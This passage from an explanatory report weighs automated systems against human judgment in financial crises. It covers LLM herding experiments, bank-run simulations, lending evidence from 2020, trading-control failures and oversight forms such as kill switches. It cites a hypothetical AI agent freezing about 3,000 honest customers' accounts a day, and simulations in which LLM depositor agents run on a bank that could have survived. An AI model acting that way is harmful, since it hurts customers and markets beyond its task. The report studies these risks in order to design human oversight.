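Investors also consider what the central bank will do. If they expect it to lend freely or stop prices falling below a certain level, they have less to lose by staying, so fewer of them run and the central bank may not need to act. If they expect it to respond late, they have a reason to leave early.

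Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, conclude that keeping a human in the loop for each intervention would be too slow and might make a crisis more likely. They want central banks to commit in advance to lending that starts automatically when market indicators reach set levels. Banks would have to provide collateral, assets the central bank can keep if a loan isn't repaid. This would protect the central bank and discourage banks from treating guaranteed help as a reason to take extra risks.

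The argument for speed is convincing, but an automatic facility follows a fixed rule that people wrote before they knew what the crisis would look like. The capital multiplier that rose with trading losses in March 2020 was automatic too, and supervisors had to override it within weeks. A central bank could reduce this risk by starting the lending automatically and having officials decide within hours whether to continue it.

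### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

People can start a bank run without AI and leave staff almost no time to respond. On the afternoon of Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. On Thursday, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected requests for about $100 billion more on Friday, but regulators closed it that morning, less than two days after the announcement.

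Spread over a ten-hour day, $42 billion in withdrawal requests is $70 million a minute. If the bank's managers had spent an hour discussing what to do, customers would have asked for another $4.2 billion.

Many of those customers were technology companies that shared the same investors and read the same messages. Most of the money was above the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance, so they had good reason to withdraw it, and they could do so online. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, they had a strong public signal and p was already close to 1. AI might have made the run somewhat faster, but much of the danger existed without it.

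### Whether language models follow the crowd

Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI systems are rational and work out the consequences. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested how language models behave. In their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, using language models in place of the professionals.

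In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader receives a private hint about its value that is right 70% of the time. In each round, traders see the price and all earlier trades, then say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing. One of them trades, and the price adjusts before the next round. Traders are herding when they follow earlier trades regardless of their hint.

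In this first version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so herding is never profitable. In another version, there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed. Traders who receive a hint know that it has changed, but whoever sets the price doesn't, so the price reacts too little to each trade and herding can be profitable.

Hansen and Lee used four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. The table compares the models' average decisions with those of the professionals.

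| Share of decisions | Professionals, herding never pays | Models, herding never pays | Professionals, herding can pay | Models, herding can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private hint | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Made the same trade whatever the hint | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Of which, followed the crowd | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Did nothing whatever the hint | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |

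The models never herded, but the professionals seldom did either. The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. In a later presentation of the results, Hansen and Lee (2026) report that when herding never paid, Llama 3 followed its hint in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in only 37%.

The models' independence was partly a mistake, because they ignored useful information in earlier trades. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold. The price was 62, and Claude 3.7 said it would sell if it received a bad hint, because the hint alone implied a value of 30. The hint and the earlier trades together implied an average value of 83, so Claude 3.7 should have chosen to buy.

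When Hansen and Lee explained to the models how to maximize profit, the models profitably followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A bank that used such a model for trading would probably give it similar instructions, and would then lose the independence that made the first result reassuring. The models also did much worse when red stood for good news and green for bad. They traded against their own hint in 25% of decisions, which they had never done with the original colors.

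In *AI and Financial Stability*, a conference response to the paper, Liu doubts how well the experiment matches real markets. Almost all the information an AI system has is public, so it is unclear what a private hint would be in practice. If 20 banks use the same data and similar models, each system can follow its own hint and all 20 will still sell at once. Hansen and Lee say they did not study this risk.

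#### Contrary results from 2026

Newer experiments are less reassuring. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked groups of AI agents to recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Across 13 models, seeing these counts shifted recommendations from the agents' independent choices about nine times as much as in a similar experiment with people. When the songs were also sorted by popularity, the effect was four times as large as for people. More capable models were less affected, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the songs were sorted.

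The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to real music and chose what to download. The results may conflict because the song task also differs from trading. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each purchase raises the price, so following the crowd becomes more expensive, whereas recommending a popular song costs nothing.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated something closer to a real bank run. In each simulation, the same language model played all 15 depositors, who decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed. The depositors saw the bank's finances one round late and couldn't communicate. The bank failed in 27 of 35 simulations (77%). It failed every time with four of the seven models, but never with DeepSeek's.

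That failure rate can't be used to predict how often real banks would fail. Fu and colleagues deliberately set up the bank so that it could easily survive or fail, and they had no human depositors for comparison. But the agents repeatedly made a bank fail that could have survived, even though nobody had told them to.

Using a variety of models may not be enough to keep markets stable. According to *Machine Spirits* (2026), simulated markets with a mix of language models can swing widely without any outside shock, and profitable agents can add to the swings.

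### An AI cash manager

Banks also depend on each other for the cash to make payments. In many countries, large payments between banks settle one at a time, and each bank needs money in its central bank account to send them. Much of that money comes from other banks' payments earlier the same day. A cash manager therefore has to decide how much money to set aside in the morning and which payments to delay.

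In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 model on three simplified cash management tasks. In the simplest, the bank has $10 and must decide when to send two $1 payments, knowing that an urgent $10 payment might come up in the next period. The model delayed both $1 payments in all ten runs. In the two more complicated tests, it gave its most common answer in nine and eight of ten runs, respectively.

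Aldasoro and Desai see this as evidence that the model understands caution. When they set the chance of the urgent payment at only 0.1%, the model still delayed the small ones in seven runs out of ten. Delaying $2 for certain to avoid a 0.1% chance of delaying $10 makes sense only if delaying the urgent payment costs more than 200 times as much per dollar. The prompt gave no costs, so the model had no basis for assuming such a large difference.

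The problem is larger when several banks hold back payments. Suppose two banks each have $10 and each owe the other two payments of $1. If both send their payments, both still have $10 and could make an urgent payment. If both wait, they also have $10, but four payments are late and neither bank is safer. But a bank that pays while the other waits is left with $8, so each has a reason to wait. Across many banks, the result can be gridlock, in which banks delay their payments because they are waiting to be paid.

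In another test, the model had to decide how much money to set aside in advance. It chose $5, which was enough only because the prompt put the chance of each expected payment from another bank at 99%. In a crisis, those banks might be using the same software to hold back their own payments, and the 99% would no longer apply. Aldasoro and Desai tested only one agent at a time and left interaction between banks to later research. In the journal version of the paper, they make the more modest claim that such models can assist with cash management.

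### Whether people coordinate better

People can telephone another bank, agree to wait or ask the central bank for a loan. Some evidence suggests that this works. In September 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the main creditors of Long-Term Capital Management, a failing hedge fund. Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion, which let the fund sell its assets gradually. On 16 March 2023, a week after the run on Silicon Valley Bank, 11 large American banks deposited $30 billion with First Republic, which was also losing customers. First Republic still failed on 1 May, but regulators had gained more than six weeks to find a buyer.

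Banks can also lose money by stopping to talk. In March 2021, the investment firm Archegos could not pay what it owed to the banks that had financed its trades. Some of the banks discussed selling gradually together, but they were not bound to do so. Danielsson reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley sold almost immediately and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse hesitated and held long meetings. Nomura lost about $2 billion and Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion.

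These are famous cases rather than a fair sample, so we can't tell from them how often attempts to coordinate succeed. The successful attempts all involved a small number of firms with at least a few days to negotiate, whereas Silicon Valley Bank had thousands of worried customers and less than two days.

Automated systems can coordinate too. Fu and colleagues repeated their bank-run simulation but let depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. The bank then survived in 26 of 35 runs instead of 8. It survived in 25 when it arranged agreements without any payment, but in only 19 when it offered to pay depositors to stay, partly because the promised payments weakened its finances. Early commitments also helped. Across the simulations, 82% of runs succeeded when depositors or lenders had committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, compared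 with 37% when they had committed 10% or less.

These results suggest that a binding agreement made early matters more than whether people or software make the decisions. People still have an advantage, because they can negotiate an agreement nobody has planned for, and a central bank can lend on terms it invents over a weekend. But they need time and preparation. Silicon Valley Bank's staff tried to borrow from the Federal Reserve during the run. According to the Federal Reserve's own 2023 review, the bank had pledged little collateral in advance, had not tested the borrowing procedure in 2022 or 2023, and could not transfer its securities to the Federal Reserve quickly enough.

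## Whether people decide better than models in a crisis

Researchers have compared people with models most closely in lending, because borrowers eventually repay or default. In ordinary times, models do at least as well as loan officers who work without them, though officers can sometimes improve on a model's score. Nearly all the direct evidence about crises comes from the 2020 pandemic. Some models became less reliable then, but nobody has shown convincingly that people made better decisions.

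Comparing default rates on loans approved by staff and by software would be unfair to staff, because lenders usually let software decide the easy applications and pass the doubtful ones to staff. The loans that staff approve would therefore default more often even if staff and software judged risk equally well. A fair test has to give both similar applicants.

### Ordinary times

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, avoided this problem with a randomized experiment in car lending. They compared full automation with human underwriting, in which people decide whether to lend to an applicant and on what terms. The automated loans were more profitable and defaulted less often, according to a summary in Khoei's *When Models Fail* (2025). The advantage came mainly from borrowers with low credit scores. People and software did about equally well with high-score borrowers.

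This is partly because an underwriter's interests can differ from the bank's. Suppose an underwriter receives a £50 bonus for each loan she approves. In the earlier loan example, a good loan earns the bank £400 and a bad one loses £7,600, so lending to an applicant with an 8% chance of default loses the bank £240 on average. The underwriter still gets her bonus if she approves the loan.

People can also work with a model instead of replacing it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a field experiment with lenders who used machine-generated credit scores for monthly credit decisions. A randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider for adjusting the score, and they did better on average than the others, presumably because they knew things about their customers that the score left out. This is consistent with the car-loan result, since these lenders started from the model's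 score and only changed it when they saw a reason to.

Chen, Cheng, Dou and Shao (2026) studied when loan officers add profit beyond what AI recommendations would earn alone, and how poor incentives, distrust of the model or fatigue can remove that gain. An officer who distrusts the model may override good recommendations as often as bad ones, and a tired officer may show automation bias by accepting whatever the model recommends. A crisis could easily make both problems worse, because staff have more cases to handle and better reasons to doubt the model.

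### The collapse of online lending in March 2020

The best-known evidence from a crisis concerns American fintech lenders, which lend online and don't take deposits. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) studied daily records from a platform that connects small businesses with dozens of these lenders. The lenders fed credit scores, bank statements and other recorded data into models, and had no long relationship with the applicants. The records include applications, offers and loan terms, so the researchers could tell whether businesses had stopped applying or lenders had stopped making offers.

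Loan applications from businesses peaked in March 2020 at more than double their pre-pandemic level, but by the end of the month the number of offers had fallen to less than a tenth of its own peak. In an earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (revised in 2022), Ben-David and colleagues estimate that the chance of an offer for businesses with the same records fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March. The number of loans that businesses received fell by 80% between February and the last week of March.

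The records rule out several simple explanations:

- **Weaker applicants.** The applicants looked more creditworthy than usual by traditional measures such as the FICO score, a widely used American credit score.
- **Overworked lenders.** Lenders answered applications at least as quickly as before.
- **Government loans.** The president signed the law creating a large relief program for small businesses on 27 March, when online lending had already collapsed.

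The problem extended beyond this platform. Of 16 online small-business lenders that were making loans before the pandemic, only six were still lending in the third quarter of 2020. Bank lending to small businesses did not fall noticeably.

### Lost trust or lost funding

Ben-David and colleagues have offered two explanations for the collapse. The one in their published abstract is that lenders stopped "likely due to the heightened risk of model miscalibration", meaning the risk that the models no longer fitted the economy. On this account, lenders kept using their existing models until they realized the results were unreliable, and then stopped lending.

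The first draft, *Why Did Small Business Fintech Lending Dry Up During March 2020?* (2021), concluded that the evidence fitted a loss of funding better than model risk, though model risk plausibly also played a part. The 2022 revision put even more weight on funding.

A lender without deposits can lose its funding quickly. Some online lenders borrow money and keep the loans they make, while others sell their loans to investors. When shops and restaurants close, existing loans lose value. The lender may then break the terms of its own credit agreements, and investors may stop buying its loans. Banks tend to gain funding in a crisis, because people move money into deposits.

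In the drafts, Ben-David and colleagues separated the explanations by how a lender would behave under each. A lender worried about risk would charge more and favor safer borrowers, whereas a lender without money would stop lending. Most lenders kept lending at their February level, then suddenly cut back to almost nothing without first raising prices much or shifting toward safer borrowers.

But losing trust in a model could have the same effect. A lender can favor safer borrowers only if it believes its model can identify them. If it doesn't, stopping lending altogether is sensible. The table shows how the main findings fit each explanation.

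| Finding | Lost trust in the model | Lost funding |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders stopped abruptly, with little change in terms beforehand | Fits, if they thought the model had become useless for everyone | Fits |
| Lenders with the riskiest borrowers generally stopped first | Fits, if their models failed sooner | Fits, because their existing loans were likely to go bad sooner |
| Cautious lenders made offers to applicants whom riskier lenders refused | Fits only if lenders lost trust at different times | Fits |
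| Offers fell more for restaurants and in places under lockdown | Fits, but explains little of the total fall | Does not explain the difference |
| The price of one security backed by the lender Kabbage's loans fell from 100 to below 10, then almost recovered | Fits, if investors distrusted the loans | Fits |

The third finding is the best evidence for lost funding. Ben-David and colleagues compared different lenders' decisions on the same application, so differences between applicants can't explain it. But the finding doesn't show how much money each lender had. Daily records of the lenders' cash and unused credit would help settle the matter, but almost all of these lenders were private companies. The two causes may also have worked together, since investors who distrusted the models had a reason to stop funding the lenders.

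Neither explanation shows that loan officers decided better. Banks had loan officers, but they also had deposits, collateral and generally safer borrowers. The data cover offers and loans but not repayments, so they can't show whether it was wise to stop lending. A lender that refuses everyone avoids bad loans, but it also turns away businesses that would have repaid.

Lenders may have reacted similarly in the previous crisis. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* cites a May 2008 trade article headlined "Lenders deactivate automated decision-making".

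### Car loans before and after the pandemic began

In a working paper, Khoei tried to measure directly whether people approved better loans than software did. American lenders that sell bonds backed by car loans must report details of each loan, including whether a person or software approved it. She used these reports for about 4.5 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022.

Her main comparison uses borrowers from the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen. The chance that software approves a loan jumps at a credit score of 720 at Nissan, and at 660 and 700 at Volkswagen. A Nissan borrower with a score of 721 is much like one with 719 but more likely to have an automated loan. Comparing borrowers just above and just below a cut-off is therefore a little like assigning them at random to software or a human lender.

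Crossing a cut-off changes the method for only some borrowers, so Khoei divides the difference in default rates by the difference in the share of automated loans. If the share of automated loans is 10 percentage points higher above the cut-off and the default rate is 0.5 points higher, the estimated effect of automation is 0.5/0.10, or 5 points. She then compares this effect before and after the pandemic began.

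She found no significant difference between people and software before the pandemic. Afterwards, automated loans did worse relative to loans that people approved. She also compared lenders that automated every decision with lenders that used both methods.

| Time since the loan | Extra defaults from automation near the cut-offs | Average default rate near the cut-offs | Extra defaults at fully automated lenders |
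|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% | 1.2 points |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% | 1.9 points |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% | 2.6 points |

The increase at fully automated lenders was concentrated among weaker borrowers. Within 12 months, it was 2.6 points larger for borrowers with below-median credit scores than for the rest, 0.8 points larger for those with below-median incomes, and 0.5 points larger for those who borrowed a lot relative to the value of the car. The gap between automated and human decisions around the cut-offs later narrowed, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models with new data.

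Khoei thinks underwriters noticed that payment holidays and government aid had inflated credit scores, and anticipated layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. They then approved smaller loans for shorter periods. This interpretation is reasonable, but the data don't record why an underwriter approved a loan.

#### Why the large estimates are doubtful

An increase of 14.3 points is more than five times the average default rate in the same sample. Such a large effect from automation would be surprising among borrowers whose credit scores averaged 722. After the pandemic began, crossing a cut-off raised the share of automated loans by only 5.6 points. The estimate therefore comes from a difference in defaults of about 0.8 points, which the method multiplies by 18. The method also multiplies any unrelated change at the cut-offs by 18. It implies that automated loans grew by about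 69% relative to those that people approved, which is hard to believe for similar borrowers at the same two lenders.

A general fall in defaults could also produce much of the result. Before the pandemic, 1.8% of loans just above the cut-offs defaulted within 24 months, compared with 2.5% of those just below, a gap of 0.7 percentage points. Khoei's published averages imply that the rate for both groups together fell from about 2.1% to about 0.6% for loans made after the pandemic began. If both groups' rates fell by the same proportion, the gap would shrink to about 0.2 percentage points.

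Loans above the cut-offs would then lose half a point of their advantage, even if neither people nor software had become any worse at choosing borrowers. Multiplied by 18, that half point would look like 9 extra points of defaults from automation, close to Khoei's estimate of 9.1. She allows for a link between credit scores and defaults, but assumes that the link was the same before and after the pandemic began. This rough check can't prove her estimate wrong, because the published averages are rounded and she also controls for income, vehicle and state, but it does make the main result hard to rely on.

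The comparison between lenders could have the same problem. Before the pandemic, 0.4% of loans from fully automated lenders defaulted within a year, compared with 2.5% at lenders that used both methods. When defaults fell across the market, the second group's rate could fall much further. Khoei compares borrowers with similar scores and incomes, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

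Her results also changed between drafts. In the July 2025 version of *When Models Fail*, she used 13,924 loans near the cut-offs, issued through September 2020, and found that automation's relative performance worsened by 6.3 points at 36 months. She reported no general change in loan terms in that version, but in the September version she says that underwriters became more cautious. The July version also included a simpler comparison of 312,410 loans, which showed a change of only about half a point, with automated loans still defaulting slightly less often than the others after the pandemic began. Khoei warns that this comparison is probably biased because lenders choose which loans to automate.

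The car-loan data are compatible with automated decisions becoming somewhat worse relative to human ones. They don't reliably show how large the change was, or that people made better decisions than the automated systems.

### A model that kept working

Some models continued to work well during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2023), in *Did Fintech Loans Default More During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, studied personal loans that the online lender LendingClub arranged between 2014 and 2019. LendingClub's model gave each loan a grade, using data beyond the usual credit records. The grades predicted defaults better than FICO scores did, and they continued to perform well in 2020 and 2021.

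The result has an important limit because LendingClub graded these loans before the pandemic, so the model didn't have to score applicants on a payment holiday or a wage subsidy. Government aid also helped many borrowers keep paying. The share of consumer loans with late payments at American commercial banks fell from 2.46% in early 2020 to 1.69% a year later.

A model can also rank borrowers correctly while getting the level of risk wrong. Suppose a model estimates default probabilities of 2%, 4% and 8% for three applicants, and a recession doubles the true probabilities. The ranking is still correct. But the bank in the earlier example, which accepts anyone below 5%, would still lend to the middle applicant. It would expect to earn £80 from that loan but would lose £240 on average.

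In this case, the bank's managers can keep the model's ranking and accept only applicants with an estimate below 2.5%, without having loan officers review every application. LendingClub's managers made a similar change in 2020, when they tightened lending standards and raised interest rates on new loans. They decided how much risk to take and could still use the model to help identify safer applicants.

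Evidence from China is less favorable to automated lending. Bao and Huang (2021) studied personal loans and found that fintech lenders expanded more than banks during the pandemic. According to Khoei's summary, late payments on fintech loans rose substantially within six months, while those on bank loans stayed stable. Before the pandemic, the two kinds of loans had performed similarly. But banks and fintechs often serve different customers, and the loans in the comparison dated from before the pandemic, so some of the difference may reflect which customers lost their income.

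### What soft information can add

If people have an advantage in a crisis, soft information is probably the main reason. The loan officer in the earlier example knew that a restaurant had switched to deliveries. If she phoned the owner, she might also learn that the landlord had agreed to wait for the rent, or that the owner planned to close.

Such knowledge becomes more valuable when recorded data go out of date. In an ordinary year, last year's sales are a good guide to this year's, and the phone call may add little. After a lockdown, two restaurants with identical accounts can have very different prospects, and their owners may be the only ones who know.

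But the officer has to be good at judging borrowers from what she hears. Suppose 100 restaurants with identical records apply for a loan, and 20 of them will default. With the same profits and losses as before, the bank would lose £120,000 overall by lending to all of them and nothing by refusing them all. The officer phones each owner and approves 60 of the 80 sound restaurants. The table shows what happens if she also approves some of the 20 that will default.

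| Restaurants approved that later default | Profit on the sound loans | Loss on the defaults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £24,000 | £15,200 | £8,800 profit |
| 3 | £24,000 | £22,800 | £1,200 profit |
| 4 | £24,000 | £30,400 | £6,400 loss |

She has to recognize at least 17 of the 20 failing restaurants for her decisions to be worth more to the bank than refusing every loan. That is difficult because owners who need the money have a reason to sound confident and she has never seen a lockdown before. The table leaves out her salary, but it also leaves out the value of 60 restaurants staying open, which matters to their owners and perhaps to a bank that wants to keep them as customers.

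Soft information also takes time to collect. If each call and its notes take an hour, the 100 applications need almost three weeks of one officer's work. Khoei found that lenders with both automated and manual review moved few loans to manual review during the pandemic. She suggests that their underwriters had little spare time and that new ones needed long training. Lenders that had automated everything had no underwriters to do the work.

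An officer could also add what she learns to the model's data. If ten owners tell her that they have switched to deliveries, the bank can ask every applicant about deliveries on the form. Software can then use the answers without another phone call. But until enough loans have been repaid or gone bad, someone still has to judge how much the answers should count.

### When people or models have the advantage

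People are most likely to help when they can get current, relevant information that the model lacks. They also need enough time for each case, recent practice at deciding without the model, and pay that doesn't reward them for approving bad loans. A large business loan can meet these conditions because the lender has days to decide and a wrong decision costs enough to justify several hours of work.

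A model decides better than people when its data are current, it still ranks applicants correctly by risk, and there are too many cases for staff to examine properly. This is often true of small personal loans. If only the general level of risk has changed, setting a stricter cut-off is usually quicker and more consistent than asking hundreds of people to reconsider individual cases. When neither the data nor staff judgement is enough to distinguish good applicants from bad ones, the bank may have to make smaller loans, ask for collateral or stop lending for a while.

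The choice between people and software is hardest for weak borrowers. In the randomized car-loan experiment, the software's advantage was greatest among people with low credit scores. Khoei's crisis results suggest that automated lenders did worst with these borrowers. If both findings are right, a bank that gives its software these cases in ordinary times may need to return them to staff in a crisis. Given the doubts about Khoei's estimates, the findings justify testing this hand-off, but not assuming that it will work.

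Almost all the evidence about people in crises comes from the pandemic, which was an unusual recession because governments replaced much of the income that people lost. A study by Hua Kiefer and Tom Mayock looks at consumer credit models around the 2008 financial crisis. It suggests that unstable models are a serious risk for lenders that rely on them heavily, according to regreport.info's *Paper implies ‘significant source of risk’ for lenders (especially fintechs) from instability* (2020). The study examines the models' accuracy, but not whether loan officers would have done better. None of these studies covers fraud alerts, payments or cash management, where staff have far less time and soft information may not exist.

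A bank could get better evidence by sending a random sample of applications to loan officers, both now and in the next crisis, and comparing their results with the model's. It would need about 1,900 loans approved by the officers and as many approved by the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 4% and 6%. The first defaults would take months to appear, so the bank would still have to decide in advance which cases its staff should take over.

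## Deciding in advance which decisions pass to people

Before a crisis, a bank can identify most of the decisions that should pass to people by asking four questions about each kind of decision: how soon it must take effect, whether the bank can undo it, how much harm wrong decisions would do, and whether a person has information that the system lacks. Depending on the answers, a person approves each case, a person monitors the system while it acts, the system switches to a safe state, or it continues to run automatically.

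### Four questions for each decision

A hand-off to a person lasts from when the case arrives until the person's decision takes effect. If an alert waits 20 minutes in a queue, and the analyst needs five minutes to open the customer's records and ten to decide, the hand-off takes 35 minutes. European Union law gives banks only ten seconds to complete an instant payment in euros.

The second question covers the consequences of a decision as well as the entry in the bank's records. Staff can unfreeze an account in a minute, but that won't help a customer who has already lost a flat because the freeze delayed her deposit.

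Harm depends on how many decisions go wrong as well as how bad each one is. One wrongly blocked card payment is a nuisance, but the hypothetical AI agent that froze about 3,000 honest customers' accounts a day did serious damage, even though each freeze was a routine step. The bank should therefore estimate how much damage the system could do before anyone noticed.

Banks are likely to overestimate their staff when answering the fourth question. "Experience" is a weak answer, because there is little evidence that people judge the same data better than a model in a crisis. The bank should be able to name the information its staff can get that the model lacks. For example, a loan officer can phone a restaurant's owner, and a sanctions specialist can look up who controls a company. Reviewers who see only the data the model has already used will probably delay decisions without improving them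 much.

Sometimes the customer has the missing information. The volunteer who paid 20 families after a flood could confirm within seconds that she meant to make the payments. Asking her works well against a thief who has stolen her password, but much less well against a fraudster who has talked her into making the payment herself.

The table turns the answers into an arrangement. It combines the first and last questions, because human approval needs both time and extra information.

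| Possible harm | Can the bank undo it? | Does a person have both time and extra information? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes or no | Yes | Human approval |
| Large | Yes | No | Human monitoring |
| Large | No | No | Safe state |
| Small | Yes or no | Yes or no | Continued automation |

The same bank might reach these results for some of the crises described earlier:

| Decision | Main reasons | Arrangement |
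|---|---|---|
| A restaurant applies for a £50,000 loan after a lockdown | The bank has days to decide, and an officer can phone the owner | Human approval |
| Thousands of people apply for small personal loans in the same week | Staff can't examine each case, and the bank can't easily recover the money | Safe state, such as smaller loans or a stricter cut-off |
| Customers start using their cards in new ways | The filter has under a second, but staff can lift a block | Human monitoring of the share of payments blocked |
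| A customer sends a large instant payment to a company that may be under new sanctions | The bank has seconds and can't recall the money | Safe state, in which the system refuses the payment until a specialist has checked the company |
| A customer asks when a branch opens | A wrong answer does little harm | Continued automation |

A safe state can do harm too, so the bank has to ask the same questions about it. Holding every payment would delay wages, for example, so the system could hold only large payments to new recipients and let regular payrolls through.

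The answers can also change with the type of crisis. In an outage, the loan officer may be unable to open the restaurant's file to approve the application, so it has to wait. A bank therefore needs to work through the table separately for an economic shock, a run, an outage and a sudden change in the law. For each result, it should record who is responsible and what triggers the hand-off.

### When human review is worth its cost

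Even when a person has time and better information, review may cost more than it saves. A bank should pass a case to a person when

(e_system − e_person) × L > r + d

e_system and e_person are the shares of such cases that the system and the person would get wrong. L is the average loss from an error, r is the cost of the review, and d is the cost of the delay, including the cost to the customer.

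Suppose the system gets 10% of cases wrong, a person gets 4% wrong, and each error costs £500. Human review prevents six errors in every 100 cases, which is worth £30 per case. If the review costs £5 and the delay costs £10, passing the case to a person costs £15 and leaves the bank £15 better off on average. If the delay costs £40 instead, the total is £45, and the bank is better off leaving the decision to the system, even though a person makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

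Leaving the decision to the system and handing it to a person are equally good options when the delay costs £25. If each hour of waiting costs £10, a person is the better choice only if she can decide within two and a half hours. Handing over the same kind of decision may therefore save money in the morning but lose it by the afternoon, once a queue has built up.

The bank will rarely know its reviewers' error rate, e_person, for a crisis that hasn't happened, but it can calculate how good they would need to be. When review and delay together cost £15 and an error costs £500, reviewers must cut the error rate by at least three percentage points, from 10% to 7% or lower. If an error costs £50,000, a cut of 0.03 points is enough. This is a good reason to have staff review applications for large business loans before those for small personal ones.

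#### When errors have different costs

A single error rate can be misleading when some mistakes cost much more than others, for example if wrongly blocking an honest payment costs £50 and missing a fraud costs £2,000.

| Per 100 cases | System | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments wrongly blocked | 9 | 2 |
| Frauds missed | 1 | 2 |
| Total errors | 10 | 4 |
| Total loss | £2,450 | £4,100 |

The error rates are the same as before, but the person now costs the bank £16.50 more per case, even before the cost of review and delay. She makes far fewer mistakes about honest customers but misses slightly more thieves. In practice, the bank should work out the loss from each kind of error separately, then add the losses together.

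Averages are also a poor guide to losses that could destroy the bank. A one-in-10,000 daily chance of losing £1 billion costs £100,000 a day on average, which might look tolerable for a profitable trading system, but a bank with £500 million of capital would fail the day the loss occurred. Decisions that carry such a risk need a limit that software enforces automatically, even if letting the system run seems worthwhile on average.

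### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, had no such limit when its software failed on 1 August 2012. There was no wider crisis, but the failure shows how little people can do once an automated system is losing money quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in a 2013 order.

In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the system that sent its orders to stock exchanges, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the server without the new code and activated Power Peg. The function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had been filled.

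While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short (sold shares it did not own). It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had several controls, but none stopped the trading:

- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.
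- The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders.
- The tool for watching the firm's positions relied on a person to notice a problem. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them.

Staff had no procedure for such an incident and looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg as well.

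The answers to the four questions would have favored a safe state. The trades took a fraction of a second, Knight could reverse them only by trading again at whatever price it could get, the losses threatened the firm, and staff didn't know what was wrong. Software should have stopped the orders when the account passed its limit, so that people could investigate with trading halted. Instead, Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days.

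### Citigroup's mistaken order, May 2022

According to the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 account, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Automatic controls blocked more than half of the resulting order.

| Stage | Value | What happened |
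|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million | The trader filled in the wrong field |
| Order as entered | $444 billion | The trader dismissed a pop-up warning |
| Stopped | $255 billion | Automatic controls blocked this part |
| Let through | $189 billion | A trading algorithm began selling it in portions, to spread the sale over the day |
| Sold | $1.4 billion | The trader cancelled the rest |

The pop-up contained 711 lines of warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all without reading the rest. It was also a poor safeguard because it relied on the person who had made the mistake to check it. Citigroup had no control that would have rejected the whole order, and the staff who monitored trading in real time were slow to pass on alerts.

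The algorithm limited the damage by selling gradually. Less than 1% of the $189 billion had reached the market when the trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. Even so, several European share indices fell briefly, and Citigroup lost about $48 million. In 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

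A person eventually stopped the sale, but only because the software was selling slowly enough to leave time to intervene. Banks can create that time by making a system act in small steps and limiting how much it can do each minute or hour. They can also require a second person to approve any order above a certain size, and set an absolute limit that neither person can override.

### The Financial Stability Board's forms of oversight

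The Financial Stability Board listed six forms of human oversight in its June 2026 draft guidance. Three of them are the human in the loop, the human on the loop and the kill switch, which in the Board's definition can also reduce a system's independence in stages. The other three are:

- **AI in the loop.** Software monitors the automated system and alerts people, who remain in control. Knight's staff had to watch their positions without this kind of help.
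- **Human in command.** People decide how much freedom a system has and set limits on it. The Board intends this mainly for highly autonomous systems such as AI agents. Sorting decisions before a crisis is part of this work.
- **Contestability.** Customers can challenge a decision and ask for a remedy, for example after software refuses them a loan.

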